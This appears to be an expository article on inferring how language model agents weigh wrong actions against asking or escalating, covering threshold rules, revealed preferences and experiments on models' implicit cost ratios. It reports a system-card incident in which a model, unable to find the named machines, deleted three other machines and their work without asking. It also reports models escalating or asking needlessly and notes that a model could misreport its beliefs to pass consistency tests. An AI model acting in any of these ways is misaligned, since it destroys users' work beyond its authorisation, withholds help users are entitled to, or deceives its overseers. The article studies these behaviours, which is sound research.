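# Inferring the costs language model agents place on acting wrongly and on asking

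## Acting, asking and escalating as choices with costs

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by issuing commands, such as opening files, running code or sending messages, and using each result to choose the next step. People tend to give these agents short instructions that leave a good deal out, so an agent often has to decide what the person meant. It can *act* on its best guess without consulting anyone. It can *ask* a person a question and then continue the task with the answer. Or it can *escalate* (some researchers say *defer*) by handing the decision to a person. Each option has a cost, and the agent's choice implies a view of how bad a mistake is compared with an interruption. Researchers have begun trying to infer that view from what agents do.

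A user might type "clean the folder" in a directory that holds build output, old logs and the only copy of an unfinished draft. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a coding model, gives this phrase as an example of a simple instruction that can mask a destructive command. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, describes a similar case in which a user wants a tidier desktop and the assistant starts deleting files. If the agent acts and guesses correctly, the folder is clean and the user has lost no time, but a wrong guess destroys the draft. Asking about the draft makes the user stop, read and type while the task waits. Escalating, for example by returning a list of files for the user to sort, gives the user back part of the job they wanted to hand off.

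OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company. A user authorised the model to delete three remote virtual machines that the user named. The model could not find those names where it looked. A one-line question to the user would have prevented what followed, but the model picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working directories by force. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost.

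Wrong actions vary widely in how much harm they do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing the files they could reach. Among the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data. People post about disasters more readily than about small annoyances, so these shares probably overstate how severe such errors usually are.

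An agent can also complete a task and still cause damage. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests that left room for an unsafe assumption. In one, the user asked for a script that would merge one file into another and be safe to run twice, and the agent met the second requirement by emptying the source file. The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues drew the tasks from a pool in which another agent had already done the damage, so the 37% applies to requests deliberately selected for their risk.

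Interruptions also do harm beyond the time they take. Zhong and colleagues point out that frequent approval prompts stall the agent and wear users down until they approve everything blindly or switch the prompts off, and so miss the warnings that matter. OpenAI treats needless caution as a fault in itself. One of its tests checks whether agents seek confirmation to avoid a task when the instructions are already clear enough.

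### When escalating is cheaper than acting

In the simplest version of the problem, the agent can act or escalate but cannot ask questions. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes an agent that makes a yes-or-no prediction, then either implements it or passes the decision to a human. The *error cost*, E, is the loss from acting and being wrong. The *escalation cost*, H, is the loss from passing the decision to a human, whatever the outcome. Acting correctly incurs no loss.

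Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right. If it acts, it loses nothing with probability p and loses E with probability 1 − p, so the average loss over many such decisions is (1 − p) × E. If it escalates, it loses H for certain. Escalating is therefore the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × E > H.

Dividing both sides by E gives 1 − p > H/E. Now define the *cost ratio*, R, as the error cost divided by the escalation cost, so that H/E is 1/R. The condition becomes 1 − p > 1/R, or

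p < 1 − 1/R.

The quantity on the right is the *threshold*, the probability of being right above which acting has the lower expected cost. At the threshold, the two options have the same expected cost.

Suppose the user loses 20 minutes to a mistake and spends 5 minutes taking over the decision. Then R is 4 and the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should act, because the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, compared with 5 for escalating. At 60% it should escalate, because the user would lose 8 minutes on average if it acted. At 75% the expected loss is 5 minutes either way.

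The threshold rises quickly with R at first and then slowly. It is 50% when R is 2, 90% when R is 10 and 99% when R is 100. A small error in measuring a high threshold therefore produces a large error in the inferred R. Moving the threshold from 50% to 55% raises R from 2 to about 2.2, but moving it from 90% to 95% doubles R from 10 to 20. If a mistake is no worse than a hand-over, the threshold is zero and the agent should never escalate.

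The derivation rests on assumptions that real work often breaks. It gives every mistake the same cost, although deleting a log and deleting a draft are different losses. It also counts only average losses, so an agent that gave extra weight to rare disasters would escalate sooner. And it takes p to be the true chance of being right, whereas the agent has only an estimate. The match between the two is *calibration*: agreement between the probabilities that a model states or implies and how often it is right. A calibrated model that puts 75% on each of a hundred answers gets about 75 of them right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that 1 − 1/R is the best possible threshold for a perfectly calibrated agent, and that a steady bias in either direction raises the expected cost. In the 20-minute example, an agent that overrates itself by ten points acts when its real chance is 65%, and loses 7 minutes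 on average where a hand-over would have cost 5. (To an onlooker who sees only the decisions, that agent's overconfidence looks the same as a low opinion of the error cost.)

### Three notations for the same rule

Question-answering experiments usually have no person for the model to escalate to. The model can answer or *abstain*, which means declining to answer without anyone taking over. Abstaining is the counterpart of escalating, and the same arithmetic applies, but experimenters express it in points.

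Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give a model 1 point for a right answer, subtract a penalty L for a wrong one and give zero for abstaining. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × L. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining, on average, when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the threshold in this notation.

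Subtracting 1 from every outcome turns points into costs without changing the choice, since every option shifts by the same amount. A right answer then scores 0, abstaining scores −1 and a wrong answer scores −(1 + L). Abstaining costs the point that the model might have won, and an error costs that point plus the penalty, so the cost ratio R is 1 + L. A penalty of 4 points therefore gives a cost ratio of 5, not 4, and a threshold of 80%. The penalties that Wang and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 100, correspond to thresholds from about 9% to 99%.

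A test can also score wrong answers as zero and give a credit, t, for abstaining. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the model should answer when p exceeds the threshold t. Subtracting 1 from every score, as before, puts the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of abstaining at 1 − t, so R = 1/(1 − t).

| Notation | Right | Wrong | Escalate or abstain | Threshold | Cost ratio | Setting for a 75% threshold |
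|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 0 | −E | −H | 1 − 1/R | R = E/H | R = 4 |
| Penalty L | 1 | −L | 0 | L/(1 + L) | R = 1 + L | L = 3 |
| Credit t | 1 | 0 | t | t | R = 1/(1 − t) | t = 0.75 |

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choices either. An agent that treats a mistake as costing 20 minutes and a hand-over as costing 5 behaves the same as one that treats them as costing 40 and 10. Choices of this kind can therefore reveal at most the ratio of the two costs.

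### When a question is worth its price

An agent that escalates hands the decision to someone else, while an agent that asks a question still has to decide and may get it wrong even after a reply. The value of asking therefore depends on how much the reply improves what the agent does next. Asking is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the cost of asking.

In the folder example, the agent assigns a 70% chance that the user wants only the build output removed and a 30% chance that the user wants the logs removed too. Acting on the wrong reading loses 20 minutes, and answering a question takes the user 2 minutes. If the agent acts on the likelier reading, its expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes. A clear reply would eliminate that loss, so asking saves 4 minutes on average. Handing the job over would take 5 minutes and so save only 1 minute on average.

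If the reply is clear, asking is better than acting until the likelier reading reaches 90% probability, where the expected loss from acting falls to 2 minutes. Escalating is better than acting only below 75%. At 80%, an agent that can only act or escalate should act, but an agent with the same costs that can also ask should ask. An agent's choice therefore depends on its options as well as on R.

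The user's reply may be unclear. Suppose the user answers in haste and the reply points to the correct reading only 75% of the time. An agent that follows it still has a 25% chance of making a mistake, which is an expected loss of 5 minutes. Asking the question takes 2 minutes but reduces the expected loss by only 1. The total expected loss from asking is now 7 minutes, compared with 6 for acting and 5 for escalating, so the best choice is to escalate.

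This logic comes from decision theory. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966 on the *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a procedure for agents. The agent assigns probabilities to what the user might want and calculates the expected value of its best action now. For each question it could ask, it considers the possible replies, updates the probabilities after each, finds the new best action and averages the values of those actions over the replies. The question's net value is the gain over acting now minus the cost of asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise it acts.

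A common alternative is to keep asking until confidence passes a fixed level, but this ignores the stakes. In one test by Dong and colleagues, naming the right animal in a guessing game was worth 1 point and naming the right disease was worth 10, so the same doubt justified far more questions about the disease. Across four kinds of task, with the penalty per question set at several values, their procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence level in 18 of 20 conditions.

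Reducing uncertainty is valuable only if it could change what the agent does. If the agent would delete the same files whatever the user replied, the reply has no value, however unsure the agent was. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) bases its benchmark, Ask2Decide, on this point. The benchmark treats each decision as an optimisation problem and uses a solver to compute the regret that could result from leaving a given fact unknown. It also includes facts that don't affect the plan, as controls.

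Being able to correct a mistake afterwards also affects whether a question is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares asking now with acting now and hearing the user's objection later. When mistakes were easy to correct, the agent often calculated that a question would add nothing. If the files in the example went to a recycle bin and restoring them took 3 minutes, the expected loss from acting would be 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 minutes, so a 2-minute question would waste the user's time.

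Companies now describe their products in similar terms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, says the model asks "when the answer could change the outcome" and waits for the user on consequential decisions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the model can keep working on whatever does not depend on the reply, so asking a question delays less of the work. The announcement does not quantify how consequential a decision has to be or the cost of an interruption.

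### Reading the ratio from behaviour

So far, the best choice has been derived from known costs, but an outside observer has to infer the costs from an agent's choices. Economists call a preference inferred from what someone chooses, rather than from what they say, a *revealed preference*. Solving the formula for R gives 1 divided by (1 − threshold), so an agent that acts when it is more than 90% likely to be right, and otherwise escalates, behaves as though one mistake were as bad as ten hand-overs. A model's *implicit threshold* is the threshold that best describes what it does when no one has stated any costs. Observers have many choices to study because, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note, every command an agent issues is also a decision not to escalate.

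The observer still needs p for each decision. An experimenter can supply it in the prompt or use an *elicited belief*, the probability that a model states when asked. The same model may act on one run and escalate on the next with nothing changed, so its choices don't switch cleanly from escalating to acting at a single point. Some researchers therefore fit a *discrete-choice model*, a statistical model that explains choices among a few options by their expected costs plus random noise, and find the cost ratio that makes the observed choices most probable.

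Even if R can be inferred from behaviour in this way, it may not be a stable property of the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found implicit thresholds that differ widely between models, as one would expect if each model had its own cost ratio. But a stable ratio would also have to stay the same across subjects and across *framings*, which are different wordings of a decision with the same probabilities and payoffs. If it does, a company could measure R once, before deployment, and know how readily the agent will risk a user's files to spare the user a question. If R changes with the wording, the measurement applies only to that model under that prompt, and the company would have to repeat it every time the prompt changed.

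## Theory: what choices can reveal about costs

An agent that acts too readily may place a low cost on mistakes, or it may overestimate its chance of being right. Suppose an agent applies the costs from the folder example, 20 minutes for a mistake and 5 for a hand-over. Its cost ratio R is 4, so it acts when it estimates its chance of being right at more than 75%. If that estimate is 15 points too high, the agent starts acting when its true chance is only 60%. An observer who knows how often the agent is right, but not what it believes, would then infer R = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 instead of 4.

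As DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show, a steady bias always shifts the effective threshold by its own size, so many other combinations put the switch in the same place:

| Cost ratio the agent applies | Threshold on its own estimate | Bias in its estimate | True chance at which it starts to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10 points too low | 60% |
| 2.5 | 60% | none | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 15 points too high | 60% |
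| 10 | 90% | 30 points too high | 60% |

Watching the agent for longer locates the 60% switching point more precisely but doesn't help the observer choose between the rows. The resulting error can be large. If the agent's real ratio is R and its confidence is biased by μ, with positive values meaning overconfidence, the observer infers a ratio of 1/(1/R + μ). With 15 points of overconfidence, the inferred ratio stays below 1/0.15, or about 6.7, even if the agent treats a mistake as a hundred times worse than a hand-over. With 15 points of underconfidence, an agent whose real ratio is 4 switches at 90% and appears to have a ratio of 10.

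Anyone correcting an agent needs to know whether its behavior comes from its probabilities or from the costs it places on its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be too sure of its diagnosis, or it may place a high cost on burdening the patient. Correcting its probabilities would fix overconfidence, but would not help if they were already right and the agent placed a high cost on asking.

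### Where the threshold rule came from

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case, meaning decline to classify it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the rule in terms of costs. The system should abstain when the expected loss from classifying exceeds the cost of rejecting, which is the same condition as (1 − p) × E > H, with rejection in place of escalation.

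Chow also found that the error rate of such a system can be calculated from how many cases it rejects at each threshold. Raising the threshold from 75% to 76% rejects a few more cases, each with about a 25% chance of error, so errors fall by about a quarter of the number of extra rejections. The calculation works only if the system's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. On remote-sensing images, this gave a better trade-off between errors and rejections. The new thresholds compensate for the errors in the probabilities without correcting them, so costs inferred from these thresholds would be wrong.

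Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, analyzed decisions where two kinds of mistake have different costs. For example, a bank that checks card payments can refuse an honest customer or approve a fraud. If a needless refusal costs F and a missed fraud costs M, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds F/(F + M). Elkan starts from a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. Multiplying all four by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best decisions unchanged, as it did with the minutes and points earlier. The remaining differences among the costs affect decisions only through the threshold. An observer who sees the probability at which an agent switches between two options can therefore learn one number about the costs.

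Elkan recommends estimating the probabilities first and then using the costs to compute the decision, so that an engineer can inspect beliefs and costs separately. Someone who sees only the resulting decisions has no direct access to either.

In medicine, *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits Pauker and Kassirer with introducing the threshold idea in 1975. Their *treatment threshold* is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor should treat. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H, in this formula only, is the harm of treating one who does not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%.

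Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of a diagnostic test. The doctor withholds treatment when the probability of disease is below one threshold, treats when it is above a higher one, and orders the test in between. Ordering the test corresponds to an agent asking a question. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks as well as on the treatment, so inferring costs from the choices of an agent that can ask requires knowing how much the agent expects to learn from a reply.

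Pauker and Kassirer intended their threshold model as advice for doctors, but later researchers used it to explain what doctors do, as *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* did for referrals. Djulbegovic and colleagues tested the model on 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. They presented three cases of a suspected blood clot in the lung, holding the probability of disease at 50% and varying the ratio of treatment's benefit to its harm. Fewer physicians chose treatment as the ratio fell, as the model predicts. But thresholds computed from published benefits and harms matched individual decisions less well than thresholds that also accounted for each physician's anticipated regret. Even with the probability stated in the case notes, interpreting a departure from the formula still required judging whether it came from the physician's values or reasoning.

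### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing behaviour is not enough to separate those two sources. They divide an agent into a *reward function*, which scores outcomes, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into choices and contains all the agent's rationality and bias. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

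The agent that acts above 60% confidence may count a mistake as 2.5 hand-overs and minimise the expected loss. It could equally be trying to waste the user's time and always choosing the option that is worst for that purpose. Or it may have no preferences and follow a fixed rule. All three accounts predict the same choices in every case, so observing more choices cannot tell them apart. This ambiguity is more serious than the harmless one between costs of 20 and 5 minutes and costs of 40 and 10, because the accounts differ on whether the agent is working for or against the user.

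Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest account does not help identify the true one. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any program that contains the true account can also generate the behaviour, and a few extra lines turn that behaviour into the fixed-rule account, which is therefore about as short as any. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also takes little code, so the hostile account is about as simple as the friendly one. These results assume a sensible programming language, since a contrived one could make any account short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that an account people would find reasonable is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is.

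One example is a hand of poker in which Alice holds a full house, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and be judging his hand by the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be reading his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. According to a footnote to the example, one could in practice learn which she wants by watching her when she knows what Bob holds, because her beliefs would then no longer be in doubt. The footnote also points out that people who draw such conclusions about each other already rely on many shared assumptions about what counts as rational.

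Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. For an agent that can act or escalate, three are enough to avoid their result. First, the agent must tend to choose the option it estimates has the lower expected cost, which rules out both the hostile account and the fixed rule. Second, its costs must depend only on what it does and whether it is right. Third, the observer must have some way of establishing the probability the agent assigns to being right. None of these assumptions comes from observing the agent, although researchers can test some of their consequences.

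*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies this kind of inference for yes-or-no decisions, calling it *inverse decision theory*. The decider minimises a loss that depends only on the decision and the correct answer, and the observer tries to recover a single number between 0 and 1 that describes which way the decider prefers to err. As the title suggests, decisions made under uncertainty are the useful ones for this. Agents with cost ratios of 4 and 10 both act when they are 95% sure and both escalate at 60%. They differ only between 75% and 90%, so an observer with no cases in that range cannot tell them apart. If an agent escalates every case and its most confident estimate is 80%, the observer learns only that R is at least 5.

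### Fitting noisy choices

With those assumptions in place, the observer still has to allow for noise in the agent's choices. The most common discrete-choice model, the *logit*, makes the better option more likely without making it certain. Each option's probability is proportional to exp(−expected loss/β), where exp is the exponential function and β measures how noisy the choices are. With two options this becomes

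probability of acting = 1 / (1 + exp(−[H − (1 − p) × E] / β)).

The term in square brackets is the average saving from acting instead of escalating. If E is 20 minutes, H is 5 minutes and β is 2 minutes, the saving is zero at p = 75%, and the agent acts half the time. At 90%, acting saves 3 minutes and the agent acts in 82% of cases, while at 60% acting loses 3 minutes and the agent acts in 18%. A smaller β makes the agent switch more sharply from escalating to acting as p rises.

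Fitting this formula to an agent's decisions cannot reveal the absolute size of the costs. If E, H and β all double, the fractions in the formula stay the same, and so do the predicted choices. The fit therefore cannot distinguish an agent with large costs and noisy choices from one with small costs and steady choices. Researchers usually set β to 1 and report only ratios. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical cases, using two ratios to describe how models weigh false alarms, missed diagnoses and deferrals.

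The statistics do not remove the problem of belief either. Suppose the agent overestimates its chance of being right by 15 percentage points and the observer uses the true probabilities. The agent then calculates each expected loss as 0.15 × 20 = 3 minutes lower than the observer does. Raising the hand-over cost from 5 minutes to 8 makes the model fit the choices just as well, so the observer cannot detect the error from the fit. The model returns R = 20/8 = 2.5 instead of the true 20/5 = 4.

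### Four ways to fix the belief

The experimenter can supply the probability, for instance by telling the model that a prediction rule is right 91% of the time in cases like this one. This works if the model adopts the number and if seeing it doesn't change how the model weighs the costs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* reports evidence against the second condition. When the prompt for a medical decision included a probability, the models became more willing to commit to a diagnosis and their implied cost of deferring rose. This happened even when the same model had stated that number in a separate conversation, so the prompt gave it no new estimate of the risk. Either the number changed how the model weighed the costs, or the model had not been using its stated probability until the prompt included it, and the choices don't show which explanation is correct.

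Eliciting the probability avoids putting a number into the decision prompt. The stated number need not be accurate, but it must be the one the agent bases its decision on. If the overconfident agent says 75% when its true chance is 60%, and acts whenever it states 75% or more, an observer who uses the stated numbers recovers the correct threshold of 75% and the correct ratio of 4. Random error in the statements seems to matter little. In the same study, adding noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average moved the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. But a constant gap between the probability a model states and the one it acts on distorts the ratio in the same way as the 15-point bias above.

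A third approach treats the belief as hidden and infers it from many answers about the same fact, such as bets, choices and stated probabilities. This requires the same belief to underlie all the answers, regardless of the reward each question offers, a property economists call *prize independence*. The observer also has to specify how the belief produces each kind of answer, and can mistake an error in that specification for a belief.

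Experimenters can measure the bias by varying the stakes, because they then know the costs. Suppose the prompt says that a mistake costs four times as much as a hand-over, and the agent starts to act at a true chance of 60% instead of the 75% those costs imply. Its bias is then 15 points. If the same agent starts to act at a true chance of 50% when the prompt states no costs, its own estimate at that point is 65%, which implies that it treats a mistake as 1/0.35, or about 2.9, times as costly as a hand-over. This calculation assumes that the agent fully adopts the stated costs and that its bias stays the same when they change. An agent that only partly adopted the stated costs would produce the same data as an overconfident one.

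### Testing whether stated beliefs guide decisions

Of these assumptions, the one behind elicitation has been tested most directly. Yamin and colleagues derived two conditions that a model's choices must meet if its stated probability is the belief it acts on. Their theory covers a broad class of agents that roughly pursue some goal, even if they don't always pick the best option. This class includes agents in the logit model and agents that weigh expected benefit against departing from a default habit.

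The stated probability must contain all the information about the outcome that the model's actions reveal. Suppose a model states a 40% chance of disease for each of 90 patients, but diagnoses the disease in only 30 of them. If 18 patients in each group turn out to have it, the rate is 60% among the diagnosed patients and 30% among the other 60, so the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

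This condition needs no assumption about the model's costs. Whatever the costs are, they and the belief together determine how likely each action is. Among patients with the same belief, any difference in action is therefore noise, unrelated to which patients are sick. Yamin and colleagues prove that the condition also holds for agents with the distorted attitudes to risk and loss that psychologists have found in people, so those attitudes cannot explain why a model fails it.

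However, an agent that states random numbers and acts at random would pass this test, because its actions reveal nothing. The second condition is therefore that as the stated probability of disease rises, the model should move towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient is ill. With only two actions, diagnoses of disease should become more common. If the model can also decline to diagnose, ranking that third option would seem to require knowing the model's costs. The researchers instead search over every possible ranking and spacing of the actions, and the model fails only if no ranking and spacing makes its choices move steadily in one direction.

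The theory lets the costs depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without that restriction, one could explain any behaviour by saying that the model most valued whatever it did in each case, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's empty accounts. But the restriction is not always realistic. Elkan's bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent payment, so its costs differ from one payment to the next, and losing a draft is worse than losing a log. A model might regard a missed diagnosis as worse in a younger patient. If its stated probabilities were also wrong about the effect of age, its actions would carry information about illness that those probabilities lacked, and the test would count a difference in costs as an unstated belief.

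A model that meets both conditions behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues prove that no test based only on stated beliefs and decisions can establish more than this without assumptions about costs. A sufficiently capable model could therefore misreport its beliefs on purpose and still pass such a test.

The researchers tested the models on diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions of each. The models were GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025. Each model stated a probability in one conversation. In another, it said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers counted a "no" to the first question as declining to diagnose. Using separate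 conversations kept the stated probability from influencing the decision, as it can in similar studies of people, who remember what they have just said.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict illness from the stated probability, then added the action and checked how much the prediction error fell. It fell by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% or 6% for each of the others. The average reduction was largest for the heart disease task, at 16%, and smallest for the fever task, at 2%. The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. The action therefore adds information about illness that the stated probability leaves out in almost every combination, but for the stronger models it usually adds little.

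The results supported the second condition more strongly. In nine combinations, choices followed the order of the stated probabilities by a clear margin. Another six were consistent with that order but showed no clear margin, and only Llama on the fever task violated it. Llama's stated probabilities were also the least stable. When the researchers told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reporting, Llama's answers changed by about 22 percentage points on average, roughly twice as much as they varied when the original prompt was repeated. For the other models, the change was about the same size as their usual variation.

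All 16 combinations still failed after Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities, rescaling them to match how often patients were ill while keeping them in the same order. Rescaling can correct a number that is consistently too high, but it cannot add information that the number did not contain. A logit model fitted to stated probabilities has no term for such information, so it attributes the information's effect on choices to noise or to the costs.

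## Experiments that supply the probability of being right

An experimenter who doesn't trust a model's stated probabilities can put a probability in the prompt and record how the model's decisions change as that probability varies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this with eight models. The models had to predict decisions that people had already made, so the researchers could check every answer.

The experiments used four main datasets. The first contained hotel bookings for forecasting demand. In the second, the model read the details of a loan application and predicted whether the lender had approved it. In the third, it predicted whether crd-workers had labelled a Wikipedia discussion comment as toxic. In the fourth, it saw five of a user's film ratings and predicted which of two other films the user had rated more highly.

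Each prompt also contained a *signal*, a sentence summarising the output of a decision tree, which is a simple statistical model that sorts cases by their features. For a loan, the signal might be that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The language model explained its reasoning in one sentence and made a prediction. In the next turn, it saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The baseline prompt mentioned no costs, and the models answered without extended reasoning. OpenAI doesn't let users switch reasoning off in GPT-5-mini, so that model ran at the lowest setting. The researchers sampled 250 cases for each condition.

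Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but at the same accuracy some escalated far more than others. The researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold by pooling the conditions from all the datasets, fitting a straight line to the escalation rates and finding the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. They used the 50% point because an agent in the logit model acts half the time when the two options cost the same. Applying R = 1/(1 − threshold) gives the cost ratios in the last column.

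| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost ratio R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

GPT-5-mini behaved as though a mistake were about as bad as two hand-overs, and GPT-5-nano as though it were as bad as eleven. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicts its threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-nano was more cautious than the larger GPT-5-mini.

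The ratios near the bottom of the table are much less certain than those near the top. If the 53% for GPT-5-mini is off by up to three points, R lies between 2.0 and 2.3. The same error in the 91% for GPT-5-nano puts R between 8 and 17. The data therefore support the claim that GPT-5-nano is several times more cautious than GPT-5-mini, but can't establish whether Llama 4 Maverick is more cautious than GPT-5-nano.

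### Thresholds above 100%

No finite cost ratio produces a threshold above 100%. An agent certain of being right would lose nothing by acting, so it should act even if a mistake were a million times worse than a hand-over. In the formula 1 − H/E, the threshold exceeds 100% only if the escalation cost H is negative, meaning the model treats handing over as a gain in itself.

Thresholds above 100% may result partly from fitting a straight line. Suppose a model escalates 90% of cases at an accuracy of 60% and 70% of cases at an accuracy of 95%. The line through those points reaches 50% escalation at an accuracy of 130%. If the second escalation rate were 65%, the line would reach 50% at an accuracy of 116%. A threshold above 100% therefore shows that the model escalated often and responded weakly to accuracy, but its exact value means little.

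Models also escalate too much in an experiment that needs no fitted line. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or give up points to use an expert's answer. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source. In the condition with the largest deduction, using the expert lost the model at least 1.5 points, so even a correct expert answer scored −0.5 or less, while a wrong answer of the model's own scored 0. All seven open models in the main experiment still used the expert in 21% to 94% of trials. The prompt stated all the points, so underestimating the escalation cost can't explain this unless the models disregarded the scoring.

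### How well the line fits

Several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that these models may have considered factors other than accuracy, or that escalation may simply be noisy. Either way, a single threshold describes such a model poorly. Pooling the datasets can also produce a misleading threshold. If a model switches from escalating to acting at 60% accuracy for film ratings and at 90% for loans, a line fitted to the pooled data could cross a 50% escalation rate near 75% accuracy, which would be wrong for both.

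The researchers' fifth dataset, which they kept out of the main analysis, suggests that thresholds do vary by subject. It comes from the Moral Machine, a survey in which people choose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The six models tested on it escalated between 68% and 98% of cases with the signal, and about as many without it. Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68% at an average prediction accuracy of 61%, although its threshold of 56% implies that it should have acted on most. The ratio inferred from loans and film ratings therefore did not apply to these cases. The researchers attribute the high escalation rates to the models' recognising that ethical dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. The models may also have treated mistakes as more costly when lives were at stake.

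The yes-or-no format limits how well the experiment can measure low values of R. A predictor should switch answers if its guess is less than 50% likely to be right, so its chance of being right should never fall below 50%. An agent that does this never has a reason to escalate when R is 2 or less. The method can therefore distinguish a ratio of 1.2 from a ratio of 2 only by using the noise in the agent's decisions and extending the line below 50%.

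Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, avoided some of these difficulties. They used questions with four options, where a guess can have as little as a 25% chance of being right, and fitted a logistic curve instead of a straight line. To estimate the probability of being right, they also recorded how much probability GPT-4o gave its chosen answer in a separate run without the option to abstain, then rescaled those numbers to match how often it was right. GPT-4o's implicit threshold was about 77%, which corresponds to R = 4.3.

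The logistic fit also measures how gradually a model switches from abstaining to answering as confidence rises. GPT-4o switched very gradually. At 97% confidence, 20 points above its threshold, it still abstains about 27% of the time on the fitted curve. The prompt had falsely warned the model that some questions might have no correct option, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry." The 77% threshold therefore applies to GPT-4o under instructions to be careful, and might be lower without them.

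### Whose probability the signal gives

The signal gives the accuracy of a rule for a group of cases, but the model sees the details of one case. An applicant with a credit score above 700 may also have heavy debts, so the model may think approval much less likely than the signal's 91%. If the model predicts a rejection, the signal suggests it has only a 9% chance of being right.

This can bias the inferred ratio even when the signal is accurate for the group. Suppose the accuracy for a group of applicants is 80%, but the model can tell from other details that its chance of being right is 95% for half of them and 65% for the other half. If its real threshold is 90%, it acts on the first half and escalates the second. The observer sees a 50% escalation rate at an accuracy of 80% and infers R = 5, although the real ratio is 10.

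Models may also rely only partly on the supplied probability. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that two of four families of small open models gave their own estimate about as much weight as the probability in the prompt.

### Estimating confidence without the signal

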